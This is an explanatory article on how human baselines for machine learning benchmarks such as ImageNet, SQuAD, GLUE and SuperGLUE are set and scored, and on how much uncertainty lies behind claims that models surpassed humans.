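# How human baselines on machine learning benchmarks are set and how "superhuman" claims are judged

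## What a human baseline is and how one is calculated

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run many models (programs that have learned a task from data) on the same items to compare their scores and track them over the years. Most benchmarks come with an answer key, the list of answers that count as correct. People usually wrote that key, often by labelling the items one at a time, so it contains their mistakes.

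A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on a benchmark, measured under stated conditions. It is the usual reference point for judging a model's score, which means little on its own. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that a system scoring 80% is probably better than one scoring 50%, but that both may be poor if the items were trivially easy. The crossing date is the date on which a model's published score first exceeds a given human baseline. A different group or different conditions would have produced a different baseline, and often a different crossing date.

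Different kinds of people set human baselines. One trained annotator supplied the best-known baseline for the image benchmark ImageNet. For language benchmarks such as SQuAD and GLUE, researchers relied mostly on crowdworkers, who are hired online for short labelling tasks and usually have no special expertise. An expert baseline comes from people who have trained in the task or work in its field.

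### The choices behind a baseline

Setting a human baseline requires choosing who takes the test. For *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities in language models, researchers recruited twelve high-school students, twelve PhD students and twelve IT engineers, so a single benchmark can yield three baselines. The baseline for *GAIN* (2026), which tests decisions about when to follow a rule and when to depart from it, came from crowdworkers aged 23 or older with work experience, excluding students and full-time homemakers. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments, has a baseline from specialists, about three quarters of them with doctorates. The researchers matched each specialist to questions from the right subfield, since a biologist's failure on a physics question is little evidence of how hard the question is for experts.

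A label such as "expert" does not always mean that a participant will perform better. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether readers can tell a singular "they" from a plural one. Crowdworkers who declared expertise in the English language did no better than those who did not, and local students working in their second language clearly beat both groups. The paper's explanation is that the recruitment platform's wording did not make clear that "expertise" meant linguistics.

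Human baselines also differ in how much training and pay participants receive. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, was among the more generous: 24 researchers were paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours, and to write a short literature review, before they saw their task. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) suspect that low pay held down some of the human scores they examined in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a review of language-understanding benchmarks. They recommend solid training and higher pay, arguing that developers put great effort into improving their systems and people deserve a comparable chance.

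A human baseline also depends on the time and tools people are given. The *TasteVal* researchers worked under equal limits on time and computing power, and all had the same AI model to write their code, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose as a general rule that people and machines should get the same instructions, examples, response format and access to external tools. *GAIN* comes close to this by giving people the model's prompt as their instructions and changing only the format of the reply.

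Equal conditions do not always give the most informative comparison, though. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a person driving a car with modern driver-assistance technology, because that is what the self-driving car would replace. A test of raw ability may therefore need a different baseline from a test of whether to replace people with machines.

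Testing people is slow and expensive, so they often answer only a sample of the items while the models answer all of them. If the sample is easier or harder than the rest, the comparison is biased. For *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), which tests whether a reader can find the gaps in a research plan, the researchers drew a sample with the same mix of defects as the full benchmark and compared people with models on only that sample.

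Researchers also make a less visible choice about whose answers to exclude. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) collected answers from 480 native speakers, 40 for each language. It excluded and replaced 39 participants who gave incomplete responses, failed attention checks or had response times shorter than a second or longer than a minute. This is sensible, but it sets a higher bar than including everyone who signed up, because the baseline reflects only attentive people.

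Readers can judge these choices only if they are reported. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, a developer has to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had and how their test differed from the AI's, or explain why there is no human baseline.

### How an answer becomes a score

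The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items on which the answer matches the key. Many benchmarks use something more forgiving.

Top-5 error measures mistakes in image labelling. The person or model names five categories for each image, and the error is the share of images for which none of the five matches the answer key. Allowing five guesses helps when a photograph shows several objects but the key names only one.

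Exact match and F1 are scores for short text answers. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words and averages that credit over all items. Suppose the reference answer is "heavy rain in March" and someone writes "very heavy rain". Two words overlap. Precision, the overlap divided by the length of the given answer, is 2/3. Recall, the overlap divided by the length of the reference, is 2/4. F1 combines them:

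F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.667 × 0.5 / (0.667 + 0.5) = 0.57

Exact match gives an answer zero if its wording differs from the reference answer. Someone who understands a passage perfectly can therefore lose points by quoting a word too many or too few. A model trained on thousands of reference answers has been given many more examples of where they begin and end.

### Combining several people

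When several people answer each item, researchers can either average their individual scores or merge their answers into one, usually by majority vote, and score that. The two methods can produce very different baselines from the same answers.

Take five people answering yes-or-no questions, each right 80% of the time, with errors that are independent of one another. Their average score is 80%. The majority is right whenever three, four or all five of them are right:

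10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four people are right. The vote scores 94.2%, though no individual in the group has become more accurate. A model that improved by ten points a year would pass the vote's score about 17 months after it passed the average individual score.

The gain from voting depends mostly on people making their mistakes independently. People who share a misconception, or who misread the same misleading sentence, give the same wrong answer, and a vote cannot correct an error that most of the voters make. Suppose everyone gets one question in ten wrong, and each person has an 8 in 9 chance of being right on the rest, so that individual scores are still 80%. A majority vote of five people then scores 89.0%. If everyone's errors all fall on the same questions,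 the vote scores 80%, no better than an individual. Voting lowers accuracy on a question that most people get wrong. If five people each have a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

*IdeaAMBIG* instead used adjudicated responses, meaning that disagreements were settled by a ruling rather than a vote. *TasteVal* defines its expert baseline as the best of at least two human attempts on each task. This is a demanding bar, since in the five-person example the chance that at least one person is right is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. It also isn't any one person's score, because a different expert may supply the best attempt on each task.

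### The margin from a small sample of items

A baseline measured on a sample of items is an estimate. For a score p on n items, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 90% and n = 100, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.059, or 5.9 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. With n = 500, the margin falls to 2.6 points, for a range of about 87% to 93%. Both sample sizes are realistic, since Declerck and colleagues found that people had answered 100 items on some language tasks and 500 on another. A model at 93% scores above a 90% baseline, but if the baseline is based on 100 items, its 3-point lead is well within the margin of error.

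The formula assumes the items are independent, so it overstates how much information ten questions about the same paragraph provide. It also ignores the chance error from which people took the test. Adding items doesn't correct for an unusual set of people, just as the error from the choice of items remains when more people are hired to answer the same 100.

### When the answer key is wrong

Declerck and colleagues found items where the answer key, which this section has so far treated as correct, is plainly wrong. In one, a paragraph explains what changes an object's motion, and the key marks "Mass of the object" as true but "The object's mass" as false. In another, the passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "true" as the answer to whether washing your hair with it is bad.

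Errors in the answer key limit how high a careful person can score. If the key is wrong on 6 items in 100, someone who answers every item correctly scores 94%. Ambiguous items also lower scores, because when two answers are equally defensible and the key accepts only one, a careful reader will pick the other about half the time.

A model can score above that ceiling if it has trained on data that the same kind of people labelled in the same way. Suppose it answers 92 of the 94 sound items correctly and reproduces the key's error on 4 of the other 6. It scores 96%, which is higher than the perfect reader's score, even though it is right less often. This can happen only if the errors follow a pattern. Neither models nor people can learn to predict random errors, such as a slip of the mouse, so those errors limit both equally.

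There is good evidence that labellers leave patterns in the data. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Crowdworkers who had to invent contradicting sentences often just added a negation. Declerck and colleagues recount that several groups of researchers found models could do surprisingly well on such data without seeing the first sentence. A person who takes the test without studying labelled examples has no way to learn this pattern. Taking a majority vote brings the human score somewhat closer to the answer key, because a panel drawn from the same pool as the labellers will tend to share their leanings, but it doesn't necessarily make the answers more accurate.

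### What "superhuman" can mean

Even if a benchmark's answer key has no errors, "better than humans" can mean at least four things: better than the average person, the average expert, the best expert, or a group of people working together.

The average person is the lowest of these bars, and how low depends on the task. Most adults cannot read Finnish, so a bad Finnish translation program beats the average adult. Definitions therefore tend to narrow the pool. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and would rank a system by the percentage of them it outperforms. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult". Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. On their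 scale, a system is "competent" at the 50th percentile of that group, "expert" at the 90th and "exceptional" at the 99th, and it is "superhuman" only if it outperforms all humans.

That last bar is hard to measure. Burnell and colleagues note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify, and that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. The top score in a sample depends on one person's performance and tends to rise as more people take the test, so the best score among 36 volunteers doesn't establish the best score a human could get.

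Using a group as the baseline raises the standard further. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), "superforecaster-level" can refer to the top individual experts or to the combined predictions of several, and the voting arithmetic above shows how far apart those could be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the most demanding standard of these. It requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The definition specifies a date because human performance improves with better tools. Without some such limit, people could in principle match any machine by building it and using it as a tool.

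*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions of general AI as beating humans leave "human" unspecified, and that they appear to succeed because someone has quietly chosen a favourable comparison group. This criticism is fair when a claim of superhuman performance doesn't say which humans were tested or how, but it is much weaker when the claim names its group and conditions, because anyone can then dispute the claim on its merits.

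In chess, the Fredkin Prize set three human standards in advance, and computers met them years apart. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, $5,000 went to the builders of Belle, the first machine to reach master status, and $10,000 went in 1989 to the builders of Deep Thought, the first to reach international master status. The last $100,000 was for beating a world champion, so the human opponent could not be dismissed as weak or badly paid. IBM's Deep Blue lost a six-game match to the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. The Los Angeles Times, in *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*, reported that the award had been on offer for 17 years.

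Deep Blue won two games and lost one in a match of only six. Morris and colleagues rate it "exceptional", one level below "superhuman", which they reserve in chess for later programs such as AlphaZero and Stockfish. Burden asks whether a machine that could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur would be good at chess, a question that a match against one opponent, however strong, cannot settle.

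## ImageNet: one trained annotator and the later re-measurements

The best-known human baseline in computer vision is a top-5 error of 5.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It comes from one man, Andrej Karpathy, who spent about a week on the task in 2014.

From 2010, ImageNet's organisers ran a yearly competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Entrants trained their models on 1.2 million labelled images, and the organisers scored the models on 100,000 test images whose labels they kept secret. Another 50,000 images, the validation set, had public labels.

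Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, explains why people score below 100% even though people supplied the labels. To collect pictures of Border Terriers, the organisers searched the web for the name and asked crowdworkers whether each result showed one. The crowdworkers only had to answer yes or no about a named breed, whereas someone taking the test has to pick the breed out of 1,000 categories.

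### How Karpathy got 5.1%

Karpathy worked in the Stanford lab that organised the competition. He wanted a human error rate to compare with the 6.7% of GoogLeNet, Google's winning entry for 2014. He first considered crowdworkers and paid undergraduates, then held a labelling session for the experts in his lab. He used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list from 1,000 categories to about 100, but people still overlooked categories and made errors on up to 13–15% of images. He then trained himself and did the labelling alone, so the baseline comes from one person who was unusually willing to practise, even compared with others in a computer vision lab.

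*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the full protocol. A web page showed the test image beside the list of categories, with similar categories next to one another and 13 example images for each. The annotator could scroll or search by text, and chose five categories. Karpathy practised on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, which took roughly 25 hours. He recognised some images at once, but a breed of dog or species of monkey could take several minutes.

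Karpathy's error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. Russakovsky and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.022, from a test that treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples. Their counts also allow an image-by-image comparison. Karpathy and GoogLeNet both failed on 30 images, only Karpathy failed on 46, and only GoogLeNet failed on 72. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this favourable to Karpathy would happen about once in a hundred tries. The evidence for his lead in September 2014 is therefore, if anything, stronger than the published p-value suggests.

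Karpathy and GoogLeNet made different kinds of mistakes. Confusing closely related categories caused 37% of Karpathy's errors and 7% of GoogLeNet's (the list has more than 100 breeds of dog). Another 24% of Karpathy's errors happened because he didn't know, or had forgotten, that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet did worse than he did on photographs with colour filters and on small or thin objects, which caused 21% of its errors and none of his.

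About 18 of the annotator's errors came from not knowing the list of classes, which has little to do with eyesight. Without them, his error would have been 3.9%. More practice would probably have removed some of them, so 5.1% is better read as the score of a person who had practiced on 500 images than as a limit on what people can do.

### The second annotator and the "optimistic" pair

Karpathy persuaded one other expert labeller to take the test. This annotator practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%, while GoogLeNet's error on those images was 5.8%. Nearly half of the annotator's mistakes came from failing to spot the right category in the list. Russakovsky and colleagues conclude that people need considerable training to compete. That is plausible, but the two annotators no doubt differed in much besides practice, so comparing them cannot show how much of the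 gap between them is due to training. The paper calls both of them expert annotators, so "expert error on ImageNet" could have meant Karpathy's 5.1% or the second annotator's 12.0%.

Both annotators labelled 204 of the images. They were both right on 174 and both wrong on 5. Russakovsky and colleagues think the answer key is wrong for two of those 5. Counting an image as correct if either person got it right gives an "optimistic" human error of 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet.

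No pair of people could reliably achieve that score by working this way, because it assumes that someone always knows which of the two to believe. It also allows them up to ten guesses per image, while GoogLeNet had five. With only 5 errors, the 95% range is very wide, from about 0.8% to 5.6%. The result is useful because it shows that the two people mostly failed on different images, which is when combining answers helps.

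In a February 2015 update, Karpathy described human accuracy as a trade-off between error and effort rather than a single point. He estimated that his labmates, with almost no training, had error rates of up to 15%. He guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might reach 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic limit.

### The 2015 claim to have passed human performance

That update followed a claim by four Microsoft researchers. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the full test set and called it the first published result to surpass humans on the task.

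Their lead over Karpathy was 0.16 percentage points. By the margin formula in the previous section, his score is uncertain by 1.1 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.051 × 0.949/1500) = 0.011

Karpathy's error on the full test set could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.0% to 6.2%, and 4.94% is well inside that range. Someone would have to label more than 70,000 images, which would take about 1,200 hours at Karpathy's pace, to establish a lead this small. The choice of images alone could account for most of that lead, since GoogLeNet's error was 6.8% on Karpathy's sample and 6.66% on the full test set, a difference of 0.14 points.

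The 4.94% also came from six networks whose outputs He and colleagues combined. Their best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation set, worse than Karpathy's. A fair comparison would have set the six combined networks against several people working together, whose error nobody had measured.

Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that are easy for people. Their system failed on 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights. They suggested that algorithms had the advantage on fine distinctions. For example, people can easily see that a komondor is a dog, but few can name the breed.

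### Five labellers and a new answer key

Top-5 error can be too lenient. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a model that recognises a turtle can list all five and be sure of including the correct one. Allowing only one guess, however, is too strict for photographs of several objects, such as a desk with a screen and a keyboard on it.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, fixed both problems by allowing one guess and accepting any label that fits. They used about 40,000 images, half from the ImageNet validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that researchers had collected by repeating the original procedure. To build the new answer key, three team members judged each of the 182,597 distinct first-choice predictions that 72 models had made on these images as right or wrong. About a fifth of the images had more than one correct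 label.

Five people then trained for the test with exercises aimed at Karpathy's mistakes. They practised on dogs, monkeys and other difficult groups with immediate feedback, wrote a 400-page labelling guide and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience. During the test they could see 100 example images per category instead of 13. All five labelled the same 2,000 images, half from each set, in a median of 36 hours.

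| Share correct | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller E (best on ImageNet) | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Labeller D (median) | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Labeller A (lowest) | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Best model tested | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |

Labeller E, the best human labeller, scored 1.8 points higher than the best model on ImageNet (p = 0.037 in a paired test), so the paper's abstract somewhat overstates the models' performance when it describes the latest models of 2020 as level with the best human. The best model scored higher than two of the five labellers and just below the median. All five beat it on the 590 categories of inanimate objects and on ImageNetV2. The models scored 5 to 8 points lower on ImageNetV2's newer images than on ImageNet, while the people scored less than one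 point lower, which suggests that the models' scores depended partly on peculiarities of the original collection.

Shankar and colleagues also compared their labellers with the models of early 2015, when the first superhuman claims appeared, and found that the labellers were 3 to 9 points better. People could therefore do much better than the models that had supposedly surpassed them, although Karpathy would not necessarily have won by as much, because the labellers had far more training than he did.

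The main weakness of the study is that the five people who took the test, all co-authors of the paper, also decided what counted as correct. Three had seen the test images while building the answer key, but then avoided them for six months. The other two had not seen them, and both still beat the best model on ImageNet. After the test, the five reviewed the human answers mixed with model predictions, without access to their own earlier choices, and changed the key for about a third of the 2,000 images. These precautions were sensible, but people who train together from one guide will tend to distinguish similar categories in the same way, both in their answers and in their answer key.

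### What experts found in the remaining mistakes

At the same time, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new human labels for the ImageNet validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. They found that recent models had improved much less when scored on these labels than on the original ones. The original labels were also no longer the best predictor of the new human judgements.

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed the mistakes of two models one by one. The first, ViT-3B, scored 96.3% on the 20,000 validation images that Shankar and colleagues had relabelled, leaving 676 apparent mistakes. Five reviewers checked these using the 2020 labelling guide and image searches. In one case, they accepted "taxi" for an unmarked yellow car after identifying the city from a bridge in the background. They overturned 298 of the 676 mistakes, either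 because the model's answer was right or because the image or its label was too unclear to count against it. This raised the model's score to 97.9%.

The panel judged about 40% of the other 378 mistakes to be major, meaning that someone who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model labelled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. The panel reviewed the second model, Greedy Soups, in the same way. Of its 198 previously unchecked answers, the panel accepted 82 as correct and set aside 10 as problematic. After this review, Greedy Soups had 249 mistakes in total, about 36% of them major.

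Vasudevan and colleagues then used the corrected key to rescore the best labeller from 2020 on the 1,000 ImageNet images that person had labelled. The labeller scored 97.4%, ViT-3B 97.8% and Greedy Soups 98.6%. Both models beat the labeller overall, but ViT-3B did so by only four images. The labeller was still ahead on objects, with 99.0% against 98.8% for Greedy Soups, a difference of about one image. The models did better on animals and other organisms, where the labeller scored 95.4% and Greedy Soups 98.4%.

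This kind of review can only raise a model's score, because the panel checked answers that the key had counted as wrong but not answers that matched a faulty label. The comparison with the labeller is fairer than this suggests, because the human answers had already gone through a similar review in 2020, and the correction changed the human score by only 0.1 points.

Estimates of how many ImageNet labels are wrong depend on who checks them. Russakovsky and colleagues found about 5 wrong labels among Karpathy's 1,500 images, or 0.3%. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (November 2026), Guo checked the validation set against two human relabellings. The share of wrong labels was 11.1% according to the annotations from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), a project to draw a box around each visible object and revise the category definitions, and 15.7% according to the labels of Beyer and colleagues.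 The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Among images that all 66 models in one group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label according to the *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* annotations.

If the test labels are as flawed as the validation labels, 11% of them name something that isn't in the picture, and a person who listed only what was there would have an error of 11%. Karpathy and the Microsoft system both had errors near 5%, so each must then have matched a wrong label on at least 6 images in 100. Such matches are easy with five guesses when the wrong label is a similar breed or object. The 0.16-point gap in the 2015 comparison could therefore reflect skill at anticipating labelling mistakes as much as skill at recognising objects.

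Guo's main results use the two relabellings, but the study still relied on a single annotator for two other test sets that had no such relabelling. This volunteer labelled 200 images from each. The volunteer also labelled images whose correct labels were known, and missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels among them. Guo used this result to adjust one estimate of the share of wrong labels from 10% to 14%, with a range of 7% to 25%. Karpathy's baseline has no comparable check on its annotator.

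### The crossing dates

Models passed each of these baselines at a different time. They passed the second annotator's 12.0% error before anyone had measured it. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists an error of 11.7% for the company Clarifai using only the competition's training data, and 11.2% with extra data. According to the competition site (ImageNet, 2013), the organisers released the results on 14 November 2013, ten months before Karpathy published his post.

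The table converts all scores to error rates, but the rows are not directly comparable. The first three use top-5 error, while the last two allow one guess per image and accept any of several labels. The human scores come from samples of 204 to 1,500 images, and only the last two rows compare people and models on the same images.

| Human baseline | Error | Images labelled | Model result | Crossing date |
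|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator, 100 practice images | 12.0% | 258 | Clarifai, 11.7% | November 2013 |
| Karpathy, 500 practice images | 5.1% | 1,500 | He and colleagues, 4.94% | February 2015 |
| Either of the two annotators right | 2.4% | 204 | First model past 5.1% was still at 4.94% | After February 2015 |
| Median of five trained labellers, new key | 4.3% | 1,000 | Best model of Shankar and colleagues, 4.5% | Almost level in 2020 |
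| Best of five trained labellers, key revised again | 2.6% | 1,000 | ViT-3B, 2.2%; Greedy Soups, 1.4% | 2022 |

Sampling error also makes the dates uncertain. The 95% range for the second annotator's error rate runs from about 8% to 16%, so models could have passed that annotator as early as 2012, when a University of Toronto team reached 15.3% with extra training data, or as late as 2014.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that image classification took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and another 3 to reach the level of a trained one, and had kept improving for more than 5 years since. To set the untrained level, five people connected with the group tried Karpathy's interface with no time limit. Their errors ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%, which the Toronto team's model beat in 2012. For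 the trained level, the group used Karpathy's 5.1% and dated the crossing by a later 2015 model, also by He and colleagues, with an error of 4.49%.

The 14-year figure depends on counting from 1998, when LeNet, an early image-recognition network, appeared, 11 years before ImageNet existed. The 3-year figure depends on whose scores set the start and end dates. The weakest of the five volunteers did about as well as the 2011 winner, which had an error of 25.8%, and the strongest did about as well as the 2013 winner and slightly better than the second "expert" annotator. Replacing Karpathy with the best labeller of 2020 would move the end date from 2015 to 2022 and lengthen the 3 years to 10, though the scoring rule would then change partway through.

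## Crowdworker baselines on SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE

The crowdworkers who set the human baselines for SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE saw a few dozen practice examples at most, and some saw none, whereas Karpathy practised on 500 images before he set the ImageNet baseline. Models passed each of the crowdworker baselines within two and a half years of the benchmark's release.

### One worker's answer on SQuAD

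SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, has about 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Every answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected at least three answers to each test question, one from its writer and the rest from other workers. They scored the second answer as the human attempt and used the others as the answer key. They paid workers $9 an hour and suggested a pace of five questions in two minutes.

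The SQuAD human baseline measures how closely one hurried worker agrees with a few others. It came to 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as when one worker answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough".

Stanford University's leaderboard gives higher human scores than the 2016 paper, 82.3% on exact match and 91.2% on F1. The most likely reason is that the leaderboard uses version 1.1 of the dataset, while the 2016 scores are for version 1.0. The cleaning for version 1.1 included making the spacing of answers consistent and removing malformed ones. A malformed reference answer lowers a worker's score however well they read. The 2016 paper also reports a human F1 of 90.5% on the development set, a separate set of questions, which suggests that something was wrong with the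 test answers in particular.

This correction pushed back the date when a model first passed the human F1. QANet, a system from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, had an F1 of 89.0% by 6 March 2018, above the old baseline but 2.2 points below the new one. Its exact match of 82.7% was above the human 82.3%. The news reports of January 2018 that AI had beaten people at reading can only have been based on exact match, because no listed model passed the human F1 until September.

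On 9 September 2018, Microsoft's nlnet reached an F1 of 91.202%, short of the human baseline of 91.221% by the equivalent of about two questions out of 9,533. On 26 September, a later version beat the baseline by 0.5 points on F1 and 3.7 points on exact match. The much larger lead on exact match suggests that the model had learned where answers in the answer key usually begin and end. The crowdworkers could not learn this because nobody showed them how their answers compared with the key.

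The human baseline depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival benchmark, reports a human F1 of only 80.7% on SQuAD using a different method.

### A vote, and readers with practice

SQuAD 2.0 added more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer, and a reader has to recognise them and decline to answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) also changed how they measured human performance. They suggested that workers spend a minute on each question instead of 24 seconds, collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took a majority vote. They acknowledged that the single-worker method had probably underestimated human performance on the earlier version.

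The vote scored 89.5% on F1, 23 points above the best model tested. Models passed this baseline ten months later, in March 2019, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). The first to pass it on the leaderboard was a system from the Chinese company iFLYTEK and the Harbin Institute of Technology, which beat it by 0.02 points on 20 March.

Some of the remaining human errors were probably correct answers marked wrong. The researchers checked 100 questions labeled unanswerable and found that 7 had an answer in the paragraph. About half the test questions are labeled unanswerable, so if the sample is typical, a careful reader would lose about 3 points for answering correctly.

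*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) tested how practice affects human scores. Its graduate student and postdoc authors each answered 500 practice questions from SQuAD 1.1 and compared their answers with the key. They then answered about 1,000 questions from the original development set and did much better than the crowdworkers, roughly matching the best models, including XLNet, which scored 95.1% in May 2019. If their scores had been the baseline, models would have crossed it in about May 2019 instead of September 2018.

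Miller and colleagues also had crowdworkers follow the original procedure to write new questions on other kinds of text. On New York Times articles, the researchers' F1 fell by 0.1 points and the models' by an average of 3.8. On Reddit posts, the drops were 2.9 and 14.0 points, and on Amazon reviews they were 3.0 and 17.4. People scored well above the best model on all three. ImageNet models had shown the same weakness on newer photographs.

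### GLUE: twenty examples and a majority of five

GLUE, released in 2018, has nine tasks on single sentences or sentence pairs, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. Nangia and Bowman (2019) set its human baseline in *Human vs. Muppet*. Crowdworkers read short instructions for a task and practised on 20 examples with the answers available. Those who got at least 65% right could go on to the test, which paid an average of $17 an hour. Five workers labelled each of 500 test items per task (145 for the smallest task), and the majority label counted as the human answer.

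People scored 87.1 on average on GLUE. The best model on 24 May 2019, Microsoft's BigBird, scored 83.9, and Google's BERT scored 80.5. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that another model had reached 88.4 by early July, so a model first passed the human average at some point in those roughly six weeks.

That date depended heavily on WNLI, a task about what pronouns refer to, with only 147 test items. People scored 95.9% on it and BigBird scored 65.1%, no better than always giving the most common answer. This gap added 3.4 points to the human lead on the nine-task average, slightly more than the whole lead of 3.2, so the model was already about level with people on the other eight tasks combined in May. New training methods then raised the best WNLI score to 90.4%, which added 2.8 points to the average, more than half of the rise from 83.9 to 88.4.

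Nangia and Bowman call their baseline conservative, and their comparison with experts supports this. CoLA, the grammar task, is scored by correlation with the answer key, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The majority vote of five crowdworkers scored 66.4, while five linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 on 200 items in an earlier study. But using the students' score would have raised the human GLUE average by only 0.5 points, to 87.6, still below the July model's.

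The models' largest lead over people was on a task from the question-and-answer site Quora, deciding whether two questions are duplicates. People agreed with the answer key on 80.4% of pairs, while BERT, which had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, agreed on 89.3%. Nangia and Bowman could not obtain the original labellers' instructions and found it hard to write concise ones that fitted the labels, so the crowdworkers had to work without a clear explanation of the convention behind the key.

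Nangia and Bowman tested how much unclear instructions mattered by looking only at items on which all five workers agreed. The human average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points. The wider gap is limited evidence that instructions were unclear, because removing items on which people disagree removes many of those they get wrong, which would favour people even if every instruction were clear. The result for the Quora task is stronger evidence. Even when all five workers agreed, their answer differed from the key on about one pair in ten, and BERT still matched the key more often. Five people who independently reach the same answer have probably understood the question, so the key was based on some other rule.

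Nangia and Bowman also gave BERT less training data:

| | GLUE average | Quora pairs, accuracy | MultiNLI, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 20 practice examples | 87.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 |
| BERT, all training data | 80.5 | 89.3 | 86.7 |
| BERT, up to 5,000 examples | 75.8 | 82.2 | 76.4 |
| BERT, up to 1,000 examples | 70.7 | 77.8 | 66.5 |
| BERT, up to 500 examples | 68.5 | 75.4 | 61.8 |

BERT's lead over people on the Quora task disappeared when it was trained on only 1,000 examples. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, its score fell 25 points when the training set was cut to 500 examples. People needed far fewer examples to learn a task, though the comparison is imperfect because both people and BERT had already been exposed to a great deal of English. The models that passed the GLUE baseline had trained at length on labeled examples, and they reproduced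 the benchmark's labels better than crowdworkers who had been trained only briefly.

### SuperGLUE: a hundred items per task

Wang and colleagues released SuperGLUE in 2019 as a harder replacement for GLUE. It has eight main tasks and two diagnostic sets, which do not count towards the overall score. The human scores for four of the main tasks came from earlier papers. For the other four and the diagnostic sets, Wang and colleagues hired crowdworkers at $23.75 an hour. The workers practised on up to 30 examples, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the test. Five workers labelled each item, and the majority label was used as the human answer. They labelled 100 random items per task, except in the pronoun task WSC, where they labelled the whole test set.

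The overall human score on SuperGLUE was 89.8, against 71.5 for the best baseline model. Part of this gap came from how the researchers selected the tasks. They tried out candidates and dropped those where BERT beat the crowdworkers or came close. On PAWS-Wiki, a test of recognising paraphrases, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. Dropping such tasks makes sense for a benchmark meant to leave room for progress, but the 18-point gap was therefore measured on tasks where people were known to be ahead. Models would have passed the human score earlier on a less selective set.

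Models passed the human score of 89.8 on SuperGLUE in early January 2021, when Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 90.3. That 0.5-point lead is smaller than the human score's margin of error, which is about 1 point either way even when counting only the sampling error on three of the eight tasks (BoolQ, WiC and RTE).

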